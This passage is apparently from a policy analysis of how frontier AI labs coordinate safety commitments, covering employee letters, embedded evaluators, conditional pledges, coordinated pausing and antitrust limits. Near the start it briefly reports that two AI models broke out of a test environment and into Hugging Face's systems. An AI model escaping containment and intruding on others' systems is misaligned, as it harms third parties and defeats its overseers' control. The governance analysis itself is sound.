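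A growing count therefore gives a holdout the most reason to join when members promise to share something with each other. Even then, a lab would want to know which companies belong, since some have more to report. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. A reporting arrangement that included both companies might have shortened that delay, while one with twenty members but without Hugging Face would have helped less.

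### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that resembles a platform more than any of the company lists do. Its website showed the number of signatures and let more employees sign. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, and they promised nothing themselves.

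akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list from the first day, recorded 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The website put the best-known people first, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. But 267 of the signatories were anonymous. Apart from showing where those people worked, their signatures added only to the total, which makes the letter an unusual chance to think about what a count does without names.

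A public signatory count could well matter more to an employee than to a lab. Granovetter notes that the risk to each striking worker falls as more people strike, so teachers without permanent posts are likely to wait for more colleagues to join than permanent teachers are. An engineer who fears annoying her employer may similarly feel safer as one of 1,000 signatories than as one of ten. She also can't easily phone the thousands of others who might sign to ask whether they will.

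### What the counter can explain

The public counter can't explain most of the signatures, because organizers seem to have gathered them before the counter was public. The Next Web's launch-day headline, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, already gave the same total as the copy. Organizers may have told people privately how many others had agreed, so a count could still have helped. Some people may also have signed on launch day, after the website opened.

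The total reached 1,224 by the next day, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the software developer Willison. So 190 people, or 14 percent of the August total, signed after the launch-day copy was made. The public counter could have prompted roughly that many signatures at most, and some of those people may instead have been influenced by news coverage, colleagues' posts, or endorsements by OpenAI and Anthropic, which came at the same time.

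Growth also slowed, from 90 signatures in about a day to 100 over the next four days. A letter that had passed critical mass should have gained signatures faster as the total rose, at least while many potential signatories remained. Most employees had not signed, though nearly everyone who wanted to may have already done so.

Differences between employers suggest that people took their own workplace into account. According to a count quoted by thezvi, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed on the first evening, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI division. Google's figure may be too high, since the staff number looks too small to cover the whole company. xAI was missing, although its employees could see the same total as everyone else. Anthropic staff knew that their chief executive had signed, which must have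 made signing feel safer. But Anthropic may also employ more people who worry about fast progress, and the organizers may have had few contacts at xAI.

Prominent names may have attracted some of the later signatures. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, which put the total at more than 1,290, mentions Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start another lab. He is not among the well-known people at the top of the launch-day copy, so he may have signed later. If he did, several former colleagues had already signed, and they seem more likely to have influenced him than whether 1,134 or 1,200 strangers had signed.

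The company endorsements don't look like responses to the counter either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In June, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause development. Its endorsement mentioned that its chief executive, several co-founders and senior staff had signed, but gave no total.

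The number of employees who signed the letter also did not predict very well which companies would sign the White House Accord two months later. xAI signed the Accord although it was absent from the letter. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, although each had at least one employee on the letter's launch-day list. This is weak evidence, because signing the Accord meant agreeing to something different, and the president was in the room.

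The mild wording probably raised the total more than the counter did. thezvi praised the letter for saying about as much as it could without losing important signatories. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, complained that it was "softpedaling" and that a phrase like "emerging risks" could mean today's security failures to one reader and human extinction to another. The count of 1,324 therefore shows wide support for preparing to slow down, but it is much weaker evidence of how many employees would accept a slowdown at their own company.

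The organizers could have measured the counter's effect by hiding it from a randomly chosen half of the website's visitors. The three companies in the LinkedIn count had about 26,000 employees in total, so there were enough potential signatories for such a test, whereas there are too few frontier labs for one.

### Smaller developers and deployers

Six frontier labs are a small part of the industry that governments want to influence. Thousands of businesses adapt existing models or build products on them, and many have no lawyer who specializes in AI and no contact with the people drafting a commitment. For them, the published number of signatories may be the easiest evidence that the terms are tolerable or that customers will soon expect a signature. The European code on labeling AI-generated content, which has more than 180 signatories, draws on businesses like these.

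This is a good objection to treating every signatory list like a list of frontier labs, but it doesn't mean a sponsor should announce the largest total it can. Rohlfs also considered populations made up of separate groups whose members care only about one another, and found that each group has its own critical mass. If 180 signatories are spread evenly over 20 industries, the nine in each may be too few to start growth anywhere, but sixty newspapers might be enough to bring in the rest of the press. Schmalensee notes that Facebook took a similar approach by launching university by university. For a labeling code, a count for each industry would be more informative than the overall total, because a company could see how many of its competitors had signed.

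Businesses that deploy AI models could also give labs a reason to sign. If these businesses preferred to buy from signatories, more labs would sign to attract them as customers, and more businesses might then adopt the preference because they had more suppliers to choose from. In ten Kate and Niels's model (*Critical Mass and Mature Equilibria for Two-Sided Platforms*, 2024), this kind of growth can sustain itself only if the two effects are strong enough together. Suppose 10 percent more businesses would bring in 4 percent more labs, and 10 percent more labs would bring in 20 percent more businesses. Multiplying the two effects (0.4 × 2) gives 0.8, which is below 1, so each round of growth would be smaller than the last and the growth would fade.

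With six labs, percentages like these are only a rough guide, because a lab either signs or doesn't. A holdout might be influenced more by one large customer that refused to buy from it than by a thousand small ones that had only signed a list. But if many deployers made the same demand, their number could influence even a frontier lab, because it would reflect the sales the lab stood to lose.

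## Ways to get the first signatures

Suppose six labs are again considering a scheme for sharing incident reports. Each signatory now loses 3 units by signing and gains 1 unit for every other lab that signs.

| Labs that sign | Result for each signatory |
|---|---|
| 1 | −3 |
| 2 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 |

A lab that signs alone loses 3 units, but if six labs sign together, each gains 2. To overcome this first-mover problem, one lab can sign first and hope that rivals follow, or a convener can have every lab sign at once. Labs can also make promises that bind only if enough others join, and they can agree on penalties for breaking the commitment so that no lab fears being the only one to keep it.

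### Going first and hoping to be matched

Anthropic went first in September 2026 by committing unilaterally to take in embedded evaluators with employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and help assess models during training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed that every frontier lab do the same and called on governments to require it of the other labs.

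Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is some of the clearest evidence that one lab's promise can influence another's, since Altman was answering a particular rival and no list or count existed. But the two companies also shared worries. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman saying that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing a joint body to test advanced models. OpenAI might therefore have invited more evaluators in without Amodei's essay, which may mainly have affected when OpenAI made its promise and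 how much access it offered.

The companies then carried out their promises on different terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced start | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Evaluators | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Known staffing and length | Six people from METR | Six people from Apollo for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks |
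| Access | For METR, broadly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Set separately for each assessment |
| Publication | METR needs no prior approval, but Anthropic can make limited redactions | Apollo can publish unfavorable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information |

The details of METR's position come from CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The length of the OpenAI projects comes from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

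Several researchers thought OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

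By November, OpenAI had also given a different reason for the program, saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that the announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge and suspects that OpenAI was retreating from it. The Accord requires less than the pledge, since its signatories promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), and an auditor can do that job without an employee's access. So even if Anthropic's example explains what Altman said in September, OpenAI may have been acting partly on the Accord in November.

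A company can copy another's promise more easily than its practice, especially when the two have no shared written standard. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, tried to supply one within a week of Amodei's essay. Under its conditions, evaluators would have no other significant business with the lab, receive no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose their methods and the terms of their access. Such details matter in cases like Goodfire's work at OpenAI, which is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

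The letter also links to supportive posts by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. It isn't clear whether Google, Meta or xAI had embedded evaluators by early December. The Accord's deadline for hiring an auditor covers all three, so a new contract at one of them wouldn't necessarily mean that it was following Anthropic.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how he uses recruiting to drive a race to the top. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he claims, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, signing alone would be worthwhile for a lab in the example when it attracts new staff worth more than 3 units.

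Amodei has an obvious interest in this account and gives no figures. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, and so mislead its rivals about what attracts staff. Exit interviews and surveys of people who turned down offers could help settle this if someone other than the hiring company asked the questions.

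### Why Anthropic won't promise to pause alone

Letting METR in was a fairly small step for Anthropic, which had worked with it on several reviews over the previous year. Stopping work on a model would be a much bigger step, and Anthropic has become less willing to do that alone. In February 2026 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing more capable models, and dropped a pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

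In an essay that June, Anthropic argued against pausing alone. According to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, it said that one lab's pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that the world lacks. Anthropic also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. The essay came out four months after the new policy, so it doesn't prove why the policy changed, but its reasoning is consistent with the change.

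The objection is stronger than a complaint about lost sales. In the example, a lab that signs alone is worse off at first, but others could make its decision worthwhile by joining later. If a careful lab pauses and a careless one overtakes it, however, the pause may make the danger worse before anyone has time to follow. A lab with a long lead has time to wait for the others, which may be why Anthropic's policy refers to its lead.

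The two decisions are consistent if evaluators make a later pause possible. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment about pace, because they can see whether a lab has slowed down. A lab could then take the easier step of admitting evaluators on its own, and slow down only as part of an agreement. Critics could equally say that Anthropic went first only where it had little to lose. Their argument would be weaker if Anthropic promised to delay a particular model until METR was satisfied, whatever rivals did.

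### Signing at the same moment

Nobody has to go first if a convener has everyone sign together, as the six companies did at the White House in September. Some risk remains, because each lab still has to believe that enough others will sign. In the example, a lab that can't see what its five rivals are doing breaks even on average if each has a 60 percent chance of signing (5 × 0.6 = 3), and is better off not signing if the chance is lower.

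A convener can raise those odds by asking each lab in private whether it will sign and telling the others the answer. Bringing the labs together in one room can raise them further, since each can hold off signing if a rival hesitates. But labs have to trust what the convener tells them. A convener could tell lab A that lab B has agreed, and tell B the same about A, when neither has. The bluff might work, because both would then have a reason to sign, but labs that discovered it would be less likely to believe the convener next time.

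Labs also don't choose when ceremonies happen. A lab whose lawyers need another month misses the signing, and the others have to accept whatever wording they can all agree on by then. A permanent body would avoid this, because it could arrange a joint signing whenever a new text was ready. Hassabis's July 2026 essay, which prompted the three labs' talks, proposed one modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers.

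### Promises that bind only if enough others make them

With a conditional commitment, labs don't have to trust anyone's forecast of how many others will join. Each lab pledges to join the reporting scheme only if at least five labs, itself included, make the same pledge. If four or fewer pledge, none of them has to join. If five pledge, each gains 1 unit, and if all six do, each gains 2. As long as signatories keep their word, a lab can't end up worse off by pledging, whatever it believes about its rivals.

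Economists call the formal version an assurance contract. Crowdfunding websites use the same idea when they return everyone's money if a project misses its target. In 1989, Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman analyzed a game in which people choose at the same time how much to give toward a shared good, and the organizer refunds them if the total doesn't cover the cost. When the gifts exactly cover the cost, nobody can give less without losing the good for everyone. The game can also end with everybody giving nothing because each person expects the others to do the same. Bagnoli and Lipman showed that a stricter account of how rational players behave rules out this failure. Their result assumes that the players know what the good is worth to one another, but rival labs may not know this.

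Some AI safety advocates have proposed that labs make conditional commitments to precautions that are burdensome and ineffective for a lab acting alone. Each lab would promise to act once it had assurance that all the other frontier labs would too, and would explain what assurance it needed. Anthropic came close in its June essay, which said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. That is weaker than a promise, and the essay says a credible pause also needs rules on what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. A rival couldn't accept Anthropic's offer until someone had written those rules.

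An unconditional appeal doesn't solve the first-mover problem. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a letter asking all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead's explanation is that no lab could be confident that the others would follow. The large number of signatures couldn't give labs that confidence, because most signatories had no training runs to stop.

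### When a holdout benefits without joining

A slowdown in development needs a stricter condition than the reporting scheme does, because labs can free-ride on it. Suppose restraint also lowers a lab's payoff by 3 units and raises every other lab's payoff by 1 unit, whether or not the other lab has signed.

| Condition for the pledge to bind | Sixth lab's result if all five others pledge and it joins | Its result if it refuses |
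|---|---|---|
| At least five labs pledge | 2 | 5 |
| All six labs pledge | 2 | 0 |

If a commitment among six labs takes effect once five have signed, the sixth does best by staying out while the others restrain themselves. Requiring all six signatures removes that option. Any lab that refuses releases the others from the commitment, so each lab gains by joining and none can free-ride.

The difficulty is that after one lab refuses, the other five could still gain 1 unit each by going ahead without it (4 units from one another, less the cost of 3), but would get nothing if they gave up. A holdout that understands this may refuse, hoping the others will draft a new agreement for five. It should join only if it thinks there is more than a 60 percent chance that they would really give up. At exactly 60 percent, refusing gives it a 40 percent chance of 5 units, which averages 2 units, the same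 as joining.

Barrett's treaties depend on this threat, and a written trigger doesn't make it credible by itself, because the labs could later sign a new contract. The threat would be more credible if renegotiating took a year, or if the labs' boards had publicly ruled out a smaller agreement.

Requiring every lab to sign also gives each one a veto. If each of the six labs has an independent 90 percent chance of pledging, there is an 89 percent chance that at least five will pledge, but only a 53 percent chance that all six will. A sponsor should therefore require unanimity only where free-riding is a serious danger, and only among labs whose absence would matter. A trigger that names the three leading developers could be safer than one that requires any six signatures.

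### Paying the labs that pledged

A pledge that can't hurt a lab may still not be worth making. If reviewing the text costs 0.1 units in lawyers' time and the lab expects the drive to fail, it won't pledge, and neither will others that reason the same way. In 1998, the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy he called a dominant assurance contract, in which the organizer pays those who pledged if too few people do.

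If the sponsor promises to pay 0.5 units to each lab that pledges to join the reporting scheme, but only if the drive fails, a lab that pledges comes out 0.4 units ahead if the drive fails and at least 0.9 ahead if it succeeds. Pledging is then better than abstaining whatever the other labs do, so all six pledge, the drive succeeds, and the sponsor pays nothing.

A larger payment could also make the threat against free-riders credible. In the slowdown example, with a trigger of six, the sponsor could promise each pledger 1.2 units if one lab refuses, provided the pledgers make no smaller agreement. The five would then rather take 1.2 units each than go ahead for 1 unit each, so the holdout couldn't expect them to continue without it. They would still prefer success, which is worth 2 units to each.

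A sponsor might be hard to find. It would owe 6 units after a single refusal, and a sum large enough to matter to companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars might be more than any charity could afford. A government would have to explain why it was paying labs that had agreed not to slow down. A lab that was certain a rival would refuse could also pledge just to collect the money, and its pledge would then be weak evidence that it was willing to slow down. It seems better to try the idea in smaller drives, such as one among a few hundred businesses that use AI.

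### Whether to show a running total

Once a pledge has a trigger, the published total shows how close it is to binding. If the trigger is five signatures and four labs have signed, the next lab can see that its signature will make the pledge binding. A total of one after three months discourages signing, because other labs will suspect that their rivals read the text and declined. The low total matters to a lab that would lose something if the drive failed. It may have spent money on lawyers, and it may not want investors to know that it offered restraint that nobody matched.

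Under an employee pledge proposed in May 2026, researchers at the leading labs would agree to stop working on AI capabilities for some months if enough of their peers across all the labs agreed too. They could take leave, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would show how many people had pledged at each company, without naming the companies, so that the public could see that researchers were willing to stop and pledgers could see how close they were to the required number. The plan began with a survey of what terms researchers might accept.

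The plan remained a request for feedback, and its author didn't offer to run it. Those who walked out could lose their jobs, and foreign staff on some American work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The organizers would also have to confirm that each pledger worked at a frontier lab without creating a list that an employer could obtain. If few people pledged, the website would publicly show researchers' reluctance to act. According to the proposal, even that would be useful because it would weaken the case for industry self-regulation, but lab managers could just as easily cite a low total as evidence that their staff weren't worried.

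Keeping pledges secret until the trigger is met avoids this embarrassment and protects people who would be exposed if the drive failed. However, someone trustworthy has to hold the pledges and confirm that they are genuine, and the drive loses any bandwagon effect a visible count might have.

Keeping the count secret also discourages free-riding, but only weakly. In the slowdown with a trigger of five, a lab that sees five pledges knows it isn't needed and stays out. If it can't see the count, it has to guess. Pledging gains it 1 unit if exactly four others have pledged, because its pledge completes the agreement, but loses it 3 units if five others have. It should therefore pledge only if it thinks four is more than three times as likely as five.

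The best choice probably depends on who is being asked. With six labs, pledges could be sealed and opened on a fixed date. The lost publicity would matter little, since the labs can talk to one another anyway. With thousands of employees, a sponsor could hide the total until it reached a level announced in advance, such as half the trigger, and then publish regular updates.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

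A commitment to pause can also depend on the discovery of dangerous abilities in a model. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that labs test their most advanced models for abilities such as finding security flaws or helping to develop biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses the deployment of similar models. Other labs learn of the result and pause their own similar models. Researchers study the problem and add safeguards, and the pause ends once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

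Until some model fails, the first lab to sign up to such a scheme has few costs beyond testing. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the proposal leaves open which results count as a failure and which models count as similar. A lab could sign in good faith and later argue, with billions of dollars at stake, that its own model was different.

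The proposal has four versions. In the mildest, labs pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree among themselves to pause. In the third, one auditor tests every participant's models and notifies all participants if a model fails. The fourth makes testing and pausing a legal duty. The auditor version makes a scheme easier to start because each lab can sign its own contract when it is ready. Signatories would still have to pause when a model fails, and they would be most tempted to cheat then.

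### Penalties for those who sign and cheat

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models that temptation as a race between two developers. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which require money and time, or ignores them and moves faster. The developers share the market in proportion to their speed, and whichever finishes first wins a large prize. A developer that ignored precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

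With the paper's settings, a careless developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one. If the chance of disaster is 50 percent, the formulas give these average results per round:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer gets | 51 | 0.6 |
| Careless developer gets | 76.2 | 38.5 |

When the risk is between about 33 and 78 percent, each developer does better by being careless whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were careful. Below that range, the two developers do better when both are careless. Above it, they do better by being careful even without an agreement.

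Han and colleagues then let the developers commit to safety before the race. A commitment takes effect only if both developers agree, and only one who commits and then cheats is penalized, by being slowed down. In the main version, the careful partner imposes the penalty and also loses some speed. In another, an outside institution imposes it. The model has 100 developers, who meet in pairs and tend to copy the strategies that have done best.

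In the lower part of the conflict range, the most successful developers were those that offered to commit, took care when the rival also committed, punished cheats, and raced against anyone who refused. This strategy solves the first-mover problem because a developer loses little by offering a commitment that its rival rejects. It also deters free-riding, since a rival that refuses faces a race and can't benefit from the other's caution. When the risk was low, most developers openly refused to commit and accepted the risk, which is the better result in the model.

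The penalty has to slow a cheat more than it slows the developer imposing it. In the favorable case, it cut the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, while the punisher lost only 0.3. When both lost the same amount of speed, some developers that made false commitments survived. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a violator's public reputation could serve as a penalty, but earlier AI promises have been fulfilled slowly, so there is little reason to think this would be enough alone.

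The model also assumes that a developer meets one rival at a time, which would not hold with six labs. In the model, a developer can be careful with a partner that has committed and race against one that has not. A real lab develops its main AI model at one speed against all its competitors. If four rivals have signed and one hasn't, the lab can't race against that one without also racing against the four, so it again has to choose between tolerating a free-rider and leaving the commitment. Han and colleagues expect their broad results to hold for larger groups but leave commitments among many players to future work.

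Two further assumptions are too optimistic for the real industry. The model assumes that developers find out when a partner cheats, which may be impossible when a lab can train an AI system in secret. It also assumes that disasters hurt only the developer that took the risk, so its result that low-risk races are best left alone ignores harm to the public. Embedded evaluators could help detect cheating, but they have no power to slow anyone down. Chip suppliers and governments do have that power, and a contract could let a court award damages.

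### The antitrust limit

American antitrust law makes the strongest of these arrangements risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they treat some kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a joint pause has the same form as an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

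He finds that the danger varies between the versions of coordinated pausing:

| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself to pause | Little, because no agreement exists |
| Labs agree with one another to pause | High, because a court may treat it as a limit on output |
| Each lab has a contract with the same auditor | Easier to defend, but one lab's failed test still holds back another's products |
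| A law requires the pause | Largely disappears, because labs are obeying the law |

A trigger, a duty to notify rivals, verification and penalties help persuade a cautious lab to sign, but they also create the legal problem because they help to show that an agreement exists and what it says. An exchange of conditional pledges to pause would probably count as an agreement once the trigger was reached, even if no two labs had met to discuss it. Matching another lab's public promise is legally safer, but it gives neither lab any assurance that the other will keep its promise.

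Labs could reply that a pause protects people outside the market from catastrophe. Felstead sees some merit in this and thinks a court might treat a monitored pause that follows a failed test more leniently than an ordinary cartel. But the precedents aren't encouraging. When an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A lab's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general who can sue even if federal officials don't. Those risks can keep a lab from signing an agreement that a court would eventually approve.

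Alaga and Schuett think that having a third party notify the labs could avoid some of the antitrust problem. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also help by explaining when they would accept cooperation on safety. By June 2026, when Felstead wrote, they had opened a public inquiry into their guidance on agreements between competitors. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The protection Felstead describes comes from a binding legal duty, so a president's signature on a voluntary accord doesn't provide it.

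The limit applies much less to promises that don't restrict output. Six labs that each invite evaluators or publish a safety framework aren't agreeing to sell less, although rules that shut out smaller competitors could raise other objections. Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI labs because companies could use safety as an excuse for ordinary collusion. He favors a narrow, conditional exemption, which would let a sponsor use triggers and penalties for the few commitments that can't start without them.
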